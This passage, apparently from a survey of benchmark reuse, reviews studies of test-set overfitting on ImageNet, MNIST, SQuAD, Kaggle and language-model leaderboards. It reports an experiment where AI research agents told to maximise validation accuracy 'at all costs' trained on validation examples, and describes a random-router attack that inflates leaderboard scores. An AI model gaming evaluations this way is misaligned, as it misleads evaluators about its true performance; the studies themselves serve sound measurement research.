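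This weakens the argument from the slopes a little, because nobody knows what slope the harder images would have produced without any overfitting. If the slope on CIFAR-10 would have been 1.8, for example, the measured 1.69 could include a small loss from adaptation to the test set.

Small choices about which images to include had large effects. For each ImageNet candidate image, Recht and colleagues recorded the selection frequency, which is the share of crowd workers who agreed that the image showed the named object. They then built three test sets from the same pool.

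| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets had hand-checked labels, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them. The 11-to-14-point drop was measured on the set meant to match the original.

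### Noise in the matching

Much of the ImageNet drop turned out to come from selecting images, rather than models, on a noisy score. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so its selection frequency was partly luck. The makers of ImageNet had already filtered their photographs for clarity, while the new candidates from Flickr came straight from a search. A Flickr photograph with a selection frequency of 75 per cent was therefore probably a less clear picture that happened to get generous workers, while an ImageNet photograph with the same frequency was more likely to be a clear one that got strict workers. By matching photographs on selection frequency, Recht and colleagues paired clear old photographs with less clear new ones.

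Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. Somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in 1,000. These fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

In a simplified version of the image problem, the matched set behaves like a mixture. A share of it,

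n / (n + α + β)

has the right distribution of clarity, and the rest is no clearer than the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how clarity varies in the pool. If both are 2, ten workers get 71 per cent of the set right, and 40 workers get 91 per cent right.

Engstrom and colleagues showed the old and new photographs to 40 workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old photographs and 80.7 for the new ones, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the original experiment. They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the new photographs had matched the old in selection frequency. Without a correction for noise in the workers' answers, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard noise correction reduced it to 4.6, and a fuller statistical model reduced it to 3.6,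 plus or minus 1.5. On that estimate, about 31 per cent of the original drop remains. It could come from distribution shift, adaptive overfitting or biases they did not model, such as some workers being more willing than others to select a photograph.

The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). At the lower end, 0.92, 8 per cent of every gain would have failed to carry over, or about two of the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet. The ImageNet results are therefore good evidence against severe adaptive overfitting, but they don't rule out mild overfitting.

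### The lost MNIST digits

Overfitting is easier to measure with new items from the same population, and for MNIST such items once existed. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost digits from the larger handwriting collection that MNIST came from, guided mainly by a two-paragraph description in an old paper. They adjusted their program until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel. Error rates on the reconstructed versions of the 10,000 released digits were nearly identical to those on the originals, so the reconstruction itself adds very little error.

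The table compares error rates (in per cent) on the released digits with those on the 50,000 digits that researchers had never been able to use.

| Method | Released 10,000 | Lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
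| Best model tested | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Every method did slightly worse on the lost digits, by between 0.08 and 0.41 points. The ranking barely changed. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but the gap between them was well within the margin of error. Even after 25 years of heavy use of the released digits, the model that scored best on them also scored best on the lost ones.

Even these small increases may not be entirely due to overfitting. The nearest-neighbour method gives a digit the most common label among the three training digits most like it. It has hardly any settings that researchers could have fitted to the test set, yet its error rate rose by 0.24 points. The released digits may be slightly easier than the rest. Nearly half of them came from only 48 writers, all Census Bureau employees, so they are not quite a random sample of the full 60,000.

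### New questions for SQuAD

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern in language processing. SQuAD, a 2016 benchmark, consists of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Its main score, F1, measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a human one. Developers had to upload their models to a shared platform to get a test score, so Miller and colleagues could rerun more than 100 of them exactly as submitted. They collected new questions on 48 unused Wikipedia articles, using text from around the date of the original data set.

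On average, the models scored 1.5 points lower on the new questions, and their ranking was again largely the same. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of adaptive overfitting. But the slope of new scores against original scores was 0.92, so slightly less than the full gain carried over. BiDAF, an early model, fell from 77.2 to 76.5, while XLNet, the leader, fell from 95.1 to 92.3. XLNet's lead over BiDAF shrank from 17.9 points to 15.8, the direction expected from adaptive overfitting.

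The results for people suggest another explanation. Some of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their average also fell, from 95.1 on the old set to 92.4 on the new one, even though they had not spent years adapting to the old set. The new set probably contains a few more questions with ambiguous or faulty answers, which would lower the highest score anyone can reach and so reduce the best models' scores most.

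SQuAD also has a development set with public answers. Scores on it closely matched scores on the hidden test set for all but three models, whose developers had trained them directly on the development set. This fits the leakage column in the invented table.

Miller and colleagues then used the same procedure to write questions on other kinds of text. The table shows the average drop in score, measured from the original test set for models and from the original development set for people.

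| Source of the new text | Average drop for models | Average drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

A change of subject matter therefore cost the models far more than four years of competition on one test set.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions decide their final ranking on private test data, which can serve as a second test set. The public and private test data are usually split at random, so distribution shift can't explain a gap between the scores on them. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

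Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the score. In all but one, private accuracy rose almost point for point with public accuracy. The competition with the most submissions, on predicting voting outcomes, received 35,247 and had 249,344 public test items. With that many submissions, the boosting attack would gain about 12 points on a two-class test of the same size. But the competition's public and private scores stayed close together, even among the top tenth of submissions.

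In two of the next three busiest contests, the top tenth did show a gap of about one point. Public scores were too high in one, as overfitting would predict, but too low in the other.

A stricter test did find signs of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the test items would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. In most of the four busiest contests, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common in the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first entries, which had received no feedback, as adaptive overfitting would produce. But the test treats submissions as independent, although many teams use the same software, and with so many items it can detect differences too small to matter.

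In five competitions scored on accuracy, public scores were on average much higher than private scores. One, on detecting surfaces with a robot, had not split its data at random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. In the other three, either the public or the private part of the test set had at most 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues therefore don't count any of the five as adaptive overfitting, and suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

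A team can overfit a leaderboard if it tries, as happened in a contest on finding the Higgs boson in physics data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the public leader fell to eighth place in the final ranking. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, which had a sharp peak that did not appear in the private data. Because this was deliberate, it is not an example of Goodhart's law without gaming, but the same adjustments made in good faith would have produced the same peak.

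Kaggle may also make honest teams more careful than benchmark researchers. Private scores decide the prize, so teams have a reason to distrust small gains in their public scores. Benchmark researchers usually don't face a second test like this.

### Language models and fresh questions

Language models learn from web text that often includes test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that one widely used training collection contained 27.7 per cent of the entries in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A high score on an old benchmark may therefore reflect memory as well as ability, and a drop on new questions can come from leakage, adaptive overfitting or both.

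In 2024, researchers at Scale AI tested language models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 new school mathematics problems in the style of an older set, GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new problems than on the old ones, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Those models are now out of date, but later studies use much the same approach.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tests 47 public models on original benchmark questions, reworded versions, and newly generated, unpublished equivalents. To check the method, the study also used 74 models that the researchers had fine-tuned under chosen conditions, so that their exposure to test questions was known. It distinguishes a uniform effect of leakage, which raises every model's score, from a differential effect, which changes the ranking. The effect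 among the 47 public models was largely uniform, so their scores were too high but their ranking rarely changed.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models (those not yet trained as assistants) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This correction probably overstates how much leakage had helped, because a model that has memorised a question might also have been able to solve it. Fresh questions test whether the model can solve similar problems it has not seen.

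Leakage can reverse a ranking if it affects one model much more than another. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100 per cent on them, compared with 84.5 for GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74 per cent and GPT-4o mini 81. This extreme leakage was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens. With only 100 new questions, GPT-4o mini's seven-point lead is also not much larger than its standard error, about six points if the two models' errors are independent.

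New questions seem to reduce the problem for recent models too. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to guess hidden parts of benchmark items, and they succeeded much less often on newly generated items than on items from existing benchmarks. But *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that recent publication alone doesn't make a test set clean, and a new question may closely resemble material that has been online for years.

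These comparisons are better evidence about leakage than about selection. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that a field's choice of techniques can also overfit a popular benchmark, which could happen even if no test question entered the training data. To measure this effect separately, researchers would need fresh questions and models they knew had not been trained on the old ones. Few developers publish enough about their training data for researchers to confirm that.

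### What a preserved ranking leaves open

If years of reuse had added five points to every model's score, all the models would drop by five points on a new test set from the same population, but their order would stay the same and the slope would be 1. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out such a shared bias. The MNIST and Kaggle studies are more informative here because their old and new items come from nearly the same population. On MNIST, a shared bias could hardly exceed a few tenths of a point. In the Kaggle accuracy contests, apart from the five exceptions, the average gaps clustered around zero. For ImageNet, up to about five points of the drop remain unexplained, and for language models the shared bias may be larger.

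The rankings also cover a very wide range of models, so it would take a great deal of overfitting to put AlexNet ahead of PNASNet, which led it by 26 points. A researcher deciding whether to adopt a new method usually faces a much smaller difference. PNASNet led NASNet-Large by 0.4 points on the original ImageNet images, but both scored 72.2 per cent on the new ones. A strong correlation over ten years of models is little evidence that a lead of that size is real.

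The choice of models could also hide some overfitting. Recht and colleagues tested well-known designs with published code. Other researchers had already reused many of these designs on other data, and may have dropped those that worked only on the original benchmark. Any designs they dropped might have lost more accuracy on the new images, but nobody has tested them.

A new test set built by the old procedure misses whatever the old one missed. In Miller and colleagues' tests, XLNet had the highest score on SQuAD, 95.1, and still led on new Wikipedia questions, but on Amazon reviews it scored 81.7 and came fifth. A variant called XLNET-123 scored 85.7 on the reviews, so a shop that chose XLNet to answer questions about its products would have got a model at least four points worse than the best available.

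## Why reused benchmarks have misled less than theory allows

Reused benchmarks have held up much better than worst-case theory suggests. Several groups have looked for explanations in the models, the tests, researchers' habits and the recipes that succeed. Their explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably right.

### Models that make similar errors

On a two-class test, any two of the boosting attack's random labellings agree on about half the items. Real models agree far more often. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85 per cent of images, whereas models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would have agreed on 62 per cent.

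Models that agree this often also share most of their luck. If two models have the same accuracy p and agree on a share a of the items, the correlation between the errors in their scores is

ρ = 1 − (1 − a) / (2p(1 − p))

The 66 models had an average accuracy of 75.6 per cent, so an agreement of 0.85 gives a correlation of about 0.59 between their errors. If a team picks the best of several equally good models whose errors are this correlated, the expected inflation of its score is 36 per cent lower than if the errors were independent.

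Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models, all fixed in advance, could share ImageNet's 50,000 test images before the risk that any score is off by more than a percentage point reaches 5 per cent. The standard calculation allows 257,397 models, and accounting for the models' similarity allows about four times as many. They get 100 million by assuming that every image is either easy, so that all the models get it right, or hard, so that their errors on it are independent. That assumption fits the measured accuracy and agreement only if about 65 per cent of the images are easy, but all 66 models were right on just 27.8 per cent. Mania and colleagues think the true limit is probably even higher, because real models' errors on hard images are related too.

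Automated searches also produce similar models. On CIFAR-10, a program used earlier results to search for better network designs. Its 20 leading designs had an average accuracy of 96.9 per cent and agreed on 97.6 per cent of images, compared with the 94.0 per cent expected if their errors were independent. This similarity did not stop progress, and need not in general, because two models that agree on 85 per cent of images can still differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

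The main weakness of this explanation is that the measured figures apply to models fixed in advance. When researchers respond to scores, a bound has to cover every model they might have built, and with 50,000 images that number can pass 100 million by the third submission. Similarity still helps if a small set of representative models resembles all these possible ones, but researchers can't measure the similarity of models they never built. In a favourable case, where the usual bound allows k submissions, similarity could allow about k².

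### Tests with many classes

On a two-class test, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. This is why the boosting attack can flip a labelling that scores below half. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a wrong answer rules out only one class. The scores of random guesses also vary less, so they carry less information. With 10,000 items, the standard deviation of these scores is 0.5 percentage points for two classes and about 0.03 for 1,000.

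Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, studied an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the answers. They proved that k submissions to a test with n items and m classes can raise the score above chance by at most about

the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n

apart from constants and logarithms. While the square root is the larger of the two, a ten-class test takes at least five times as many submissions as a two-class test for the same gain. Their own version of the boosting attack gets weaker even faster, and would need about 25 times as many.

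The k/n term matters because an attacker can concentrate on a few items and work out their labels jointly, as in the board game Mastermind. Feldman and colleagues describe such an attack, but it requires access to the test items and, in general, an impractical amount of computation. A later paper, *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), reports exactly how the possible overfitting depends on k, m and n. For ImageNet, k/n becomes the larger term after about 50 submissions, so the proven protection from having 1,000 classes does not extend to many submissions.

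Real researchers also start with a good model, which further reduces the protection from having many classes. If the right answer is nearly always one of the model's top two guesses, the attacker's task is close to a two-class test. Feldman and colleagues used this idea to attack ImageNet, starting from a model with about 75 per cent accuracy. Their best attack overfitted by about 3 per cent with 5,000 submissions. On a two-class test of the same size, the boosting attack would gain about ten points. Having many classes therefore seems to make deliberate overfitting harder. Accidental overfitting is presumably harder still, because the deliberate attack needed a fairly elaborate method.

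### Responding only to clear improvements

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without knowing they do. If researchers build on a new method only when it clearly beats the previous best, most test scores have no effect on later work. According to Allouah and Duchi, Hardt's recent book on benchmarks repeats this explanation.

Suppose a field makes 1,000 submissions to a test with 10,000 items, and later work depends only on which submissions set a record. The first submission always sets one. If there are ten records, the other nine can fall among the remaining 999 submissions in about 3 × 10²¹ ways. Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the logarithm of this number, so it limits the gap between the tenth record's test score and its true accuracy to about 5 percentage points. The limit would be nearly 70 points if researchers could respond to every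 exact score.

However, researchers can also learn from failures. A method that falls just short may still suggest a better one, and many papers report results by class or by task. Blum and Hardt show that a field would be fairly safe if its researchers ignored this information, but they don't show that researchers actually ignore it.

### Recipes that fit into a few hundred bits

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) wanted a method researchers could use to check a particular model. They say the independence assumption behind the 100 million figure is hard to verify, and that it is unclear what the many-class result implies for real data sets. They also think a further proposal, that researchers mostly forget older results, is ultimately untestable.

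Their own explanation relies on the length of a model's description. At most 2ᵏ models have a description of exactly k bits, so few models have short descriptions. A description that lists every weight is far too long to be useful, since a million weights of 32 bits each would give a bound on overfitting of about 1,500 percentage points on a test with 50,000 items. But the description only needs to include the training recipe, because another researcher can use it to train the network again from the public training data.

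The length of the recipe depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created, then fell asleep and has just woken up, like Rip van Winkle. The referee's knowledge can't depend on the test set, so it doesn't count towards the recipe's length. For ImageNet's 2012 test, the instruction to train with a momentum of 0.9 needs no explanation because momentum was already well known. Batch normalisation, a later technique that rescales the signals inside a network, has to be explained, and its formula takes about 100 bits.

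Arora and Zhang wrote out recipes for two leading ImageNet models and estimated the recipes' length. The estimates depend on how they encoded English and on whether the referee reading the recipes already knew AlexNet's training methods. AlexNet's developers worked mainly on an earlier version of the data, so those methods may be independent of the 2012 test. The error rates count an image as wrong if the model's top five guesses don't include the right class.

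| Model | Measured error (%) | Length of recipe (bits) | Upper limit on true error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49 | 426 to 1,032 | 7.39 to 9.49 |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29 | 362 to 980 | 8.08 to 10.35 |

The limits hold with 95 per cent confidence if the estimated lengths are right. They are tighter than Hoeffding's inequality would give because the error rates are low, and low error rates vary less by chance. A recipe counts as reproducible only if it works for most random starting weights. A recipe that needed a lucky seed would have to include it, but specifying one of 10,000 seeds adds only about 13 bits to its length.

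These limits exclude very severe overfitting, but they still allow the true error of ResNet-152 to be between 3 and 5 points higher than measured, so they can't confirm that its 0.8-point lead over DenseNet-264 is real. The estimates also rely on judgement, because no actual referee trained a model from these descriptions and a modern expert can't easily forget what researchers have learned since 2012.

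### Research agents and 32-token recipes

Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent can start again with no memory of earlier experiments. Bertran, Roth and Wu, in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this to test whether good recipes really are short. All their agents were copies of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. The procedure was as follows:

1. An explorer edits a training script, trains a model and receives its validation score, then tries again, for up to several hundred rounds. It never sees the validation examples. Its instructions are neutral: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide."
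2. Whenever a model sets a new best score, a compressor reads the explorer's records and describes the recipe in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
3. A fresh reproducer receives the description, the training data and some starter code. It trains a model without any validation scores and may not tune it.
4. The researchers compare the reproducer's validation score with the explorer's.

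The eight data sets covered income prediction from census records, synthetic gene data, the sentiment of short texts, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, language modelling and the training of a reward model. The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on separate held-out data throughout. The income and sentiment tasks have only two classes, so a large number of classes can't explain the close match there. On the sentiment task, which had 20,000 validation examples, the boosting attack could have gained about four points from 300 submissions.

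Across the eight data sets, the explorers set 41 new best scores. With 32-token descriptions, the reproducers came within 5 per cent of the explorer's score, or beat it, for 38 of them. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The total was the same with a 64-token limit. One language-modelling recipe had about 30 settings that differed from the defaults, and it still worked when the compressor cut its description to 16 tokens. At eight tokens, the description left out the batch size and other important settings, and the results became much worse.

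To test whether the descriptions mattered, Bertran and colleagues also gave reproducers blank descriptions for six of the data sets. These reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the later gains depended on information in the description. On the gene data, for example, they averaged 61.8 per cent, while an explorer in a related experiment eventually reached 74.9 per cent.

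But the 5 per cent margin was too generous for some tasks. With a blank description, reproducers averaged 79.2 per cent on the census data and 91.1 per cent on sentiment. The best models from the related experiment reached 81.9 and 94.3 per cent, so even a blank description would have passed the test against them. The gene data provide better evidence, because the search improved accuracy much more and the reproducers still matched all four of the explorer's best scores.

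### One bit of feedback

The related experiment directly tested whether clear improvements are enough to guide research, by telling the explorer only whether each new model had beaten its previous best. On held-out data from all eight data sets, explorers with this one-bit feedback did as well as those with full scores, or slightly better. The exact scores seem to have added little useful information. The explorers were mostly choosing between quite different approaches, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

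The two experiments lead to different guarantees. For the 32-token descriptions, the bound has to count every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of up to 32 tokens can carry about 550 bits, similar to Arora and Zhang's recipes. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, since compressors use only a small part of the language. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model. If that model does as well as the explorer's, that suggests the explorer's recipe was short too, but it doesn't bound the error in the explorer's own score.

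One-bit feedback bounds the gap between validation score and performance on new data for the explorer's own models, because those models can depend on the validation set only through a series of yes-or-no answers. The bound grows with the number of possible feedback histories. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, so the number of histories grows from one at the first improvement to about 14 million at the seventh. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound rises from 2.4 to 4.7 points, and it holds for all seven improvements at once with 95 per cent confidence. A sharper calculation for the five classification tasks reduced the bounds to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The measured gaps between validation and held-out scores were between 0.0 and 1.9 points. The guarantee requires the researchers to fix the limits on submissions and improvements before the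 search starts.

It also requires that the agent knew nothing about the validation examples beforehand. Claude may have seen some of them during training, since most of the data sets are public. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because explorers improved over many rounds and very short descriptions failed. They suggest repeating the work with data collected after the model's training ended.

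A related problem, which is harder to remove, is that Claude's general knowledge includes methods that researchers developed over many years by testing them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A 32-token description measures what one agent's search added to that knowledge, not how much the whole field has adapted to the same images. The synthetic gene data avoid this problem, but nobody had spent years competing on them.

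### Agents that could see the validation answers

If a high score comes from quirks of the validation set, a fresh agent should not be able to reproduce it from a short description. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs" and gave them the validation examples with their labels. The researchers also used smaller validation sets for five of the data sets. The one for CIFAR-10 had only 200 examples, and they deliberately mislabeled a tenth of them.

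The explorers soon began to train on the validation examples. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out score. Fresh agents with 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce any of these 38 results to within 5 per cent. They also failed on six of the other 64, so the method caught all the overfitted models but also raised a few false alarms.

This shows that a result can fail the reproduction test, but this case was easy to detect because an agent without the validation examples can't train on them, whatever its instructions. The test might miss a smaller gain from quirks that an explorer found through scores alone. The explorers were also deliberately exploiting the measure, so this isn't a case of Goodhart's law without gaming. Because they had new instructions and access to the answers at the same time, the experiment can't show what effect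 the instructions alone would have had.

### Leaderboards with many criteria

The protection from responding only to clear improvements depends on having a single definition of "best". Language model leaderboards often report several tasks, and users may care more about some than others. Allouah and Duchi studied leaderboards where users can choose the weights. They give an example with three models and two tasks, where lower scores are better:

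| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Equal weights | Task 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If developers submit the models in this order, B sets a record under equal weights and C does not, but C sets a clear record for users who care only about task 2. A leaderboard that serves both kinds of user has to reveal something about both models.

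With a single score between 0 and 1, new models can beat the record by 0.05 or more at most 20 times. If users can compare models on any one of ten criteria, there can be up to 200 such improvements. If they can combine the criteria with any weights, the maximum grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

Allouah and Duchi calculated how large a test set must be to keep the published best scores accurate to within a fixed margin after k submissions. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows like log k, as it does for models fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches a large enough multiple of log k, the required size grows like √k. If the number of submissions rises from 1,000 to a million, log k only doubles, while √k increases about 32-fold.

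Scoring every submission accurately requires the √k rate. The proof constructs a series of models, each the best so far under some choice of weights. Any leaderboard that answers users correctly then has to reveal every model's score, so tracking only the best one gives no advantage. The result holds even if users choose their weights in advance, and even if the leaderboard names an approximate winner without publishing its score. These are worst-case results, and they do not establish how many criteria an actual leaderboard would need before it had this problem.

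To see whether real benchmarks could be vulnerable, Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria:

1. Choose two existing models with different strengths.
2. Create thousands of routers, each of which sends every question to one of the two models at random.
3. Submit the routers. Keep those that the leaderboard's feedback marks as promising.
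4. Build a final router that sends each question to the model that most of the kept routers chose.

They compared two kinds of feedback. In the first, the leaderboard publishes a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission is at least as good on all of them and better on one. In the second, it publishes a router's overall score only if that score is a new record. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions that one trial in ten equaled or exceeded. A false winner is a final router that beats every genuine model on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

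| Benchmark | Gap, task results | Gap, overall score | False winners, task results | False winners, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |

Each figure comes from 250 trials, with 2,048 routers per trial on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. The final router never came first on the held-out questions. Publishing task results made the attack more effective on every benchmark, but the attack often worked with the overall score alone. Requiring a larger improvement before publishing anything made false winners less common. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, their share fell to 66.8 per cent when task results were published and 8.4 per cent when only the overall score was. But larger margins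 can also hide real improvements.

The attack also shows that reusing a benchmark is not always safe, even when the models are similar. If two models agree on 85 per cent of questions, two routers that each choose between those models at random for every question will agree on about 92.5 per cent, which is more than the average pair of ImageNet models. A majority vote over such routers can still combine their small differences into an inflated score.

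Allouah and Duchi do not claim that ordinary development runs into this problem. Few honest developers would submit thousands of random routers, and real models may set far fewer separate records than the theory allows. But the reassuring results from ImageNet and the Kaggle contests studied by Roelofs and colleagues mostly involve one main score, so they may not carry over to developers who consult many task scores at once. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models, then test whether the resulting gains hold up on new questions for each task.

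## Selective submission, leaked answers and faulty tests

Most of the reassuring evidence about reused benchmarks comes from image recognition and Kaggle contests. Language model scores can also be misleading because a developer publishes only its best result, a model has trained on the test answers, or the test rejects correct work. Each of these problems can distort scores even when everyone is honest, though dishonest developers can also exploit them.

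### Choosing among private variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A program turns the votes into a score R for each model. On the usual scale, the chance that model i beats model j is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A 17-point lead therefore means winning about 52 per cent of the votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent.

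Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names before deciding which one to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these private tests. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles (the site's term for comparisons) and asked each model who had trained it. They found no private variants from academic labs, ten from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

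Singh and colleagues prove that the highest of several scores drawn from the same distribution is, on average, higher than a typical one. The proof applies whether the scores differ because of luck or because some variants are really better. It would hold even if every vote were perfectly reliable, and the winner's high score would then be accurate.

They also simulated how much a developer could gain but report the result inconsistently. Their summary gives about 100 points from ten variants, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points and the second implies 27. The result depends heavily on this assumed spread, so neither figure is a good estimate of what Meta gained.

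Their experiment on the real site is more informative. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, without telling the organisers, and two different variants of a larger one.

| Models | Scores | Approximate margins of error | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | ±22 and ±21 | 4 |
| Different variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | ±21 and ±27 | 9 |

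The intervals overlap in both pairs. If they are 95 per cent intervals, the 17-point gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 standard errors, which is within ordinary chance variation. That gap was still enough to put four other models between them. The 38-point gap between the different variants is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real despite the overlap.

The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points per score. As a rough estimate, if a developer tested 27 equally good variants with that much noise and published the best score, it would be inflated by about 22 points on average. An honest developer would also choose the variant with the best score, and Singh and colleagues note that developers commonly finish with several candidates and have to pick one.

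### The organisers' reply

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, and estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. The estimate seems plausible. Against equally strong opponents, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models would gain about 14 points, or somewhat less if some votes are ties.

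They also argued that the inflation fades as new users vote. If the first 3,000 votes produce an 11-point error, 3,000 fresh votes should halve it, and 27,000 fresh votes should reduce it to about one point. They consider helping developers find their best models part of a good benchmark's purpose.

New votes from the same site can't correct a preference for models that suit the site but not other uses. Singh and colleagues looked for such specialisation by fine-tuning a small model on three mixtures of data. As the share of data from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge instead of human voters. MMLU is also a poor test of conversational ability,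 so the experiment shows that the gain doesn't carry over to every test, but it doesn't show how narrow the gain is.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured developers knew they could test many variants. The organisers say that they published their policy in March 2024, that any developer could use it if the site had capacity, and that they tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

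The organisers later changed some of their rules. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, a score based on votes cast before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy also explicitly allows several private variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added that a developer who offers early public access on the site must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

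Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers see private results and withdraw a variant, and sets no fixed limit on how many they can test. The preliminary label addresses scores inflated by luck, but readers still can't see how many variants lost.

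### How test answers get into training data

The web pages and code that developers collect to train language models may include a public benchmark's test file, a copy of it in someone's project, or a forum thread about the answers. Developers try to filter out test questions, but exact-match filters can miss reformatted copies.

Leakage differs from selection because the answers reach the model through the inner loop. A chooser who compares 20 models learns only 20 scores, which reveal little about any single question. A model that trains on a leaked question can learn its answer, even if nobody compares that model with another. A larger test set makes lucky winners less likely, but it doesn't help with leakage if the extra questions have leaked too.

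A developer can also raise a score without leaked test questions by optimising towards the benchmark in other ways, for example by training on similar problems or on its answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for cases where the questions themselves entered the training data.

### Detecting a leak

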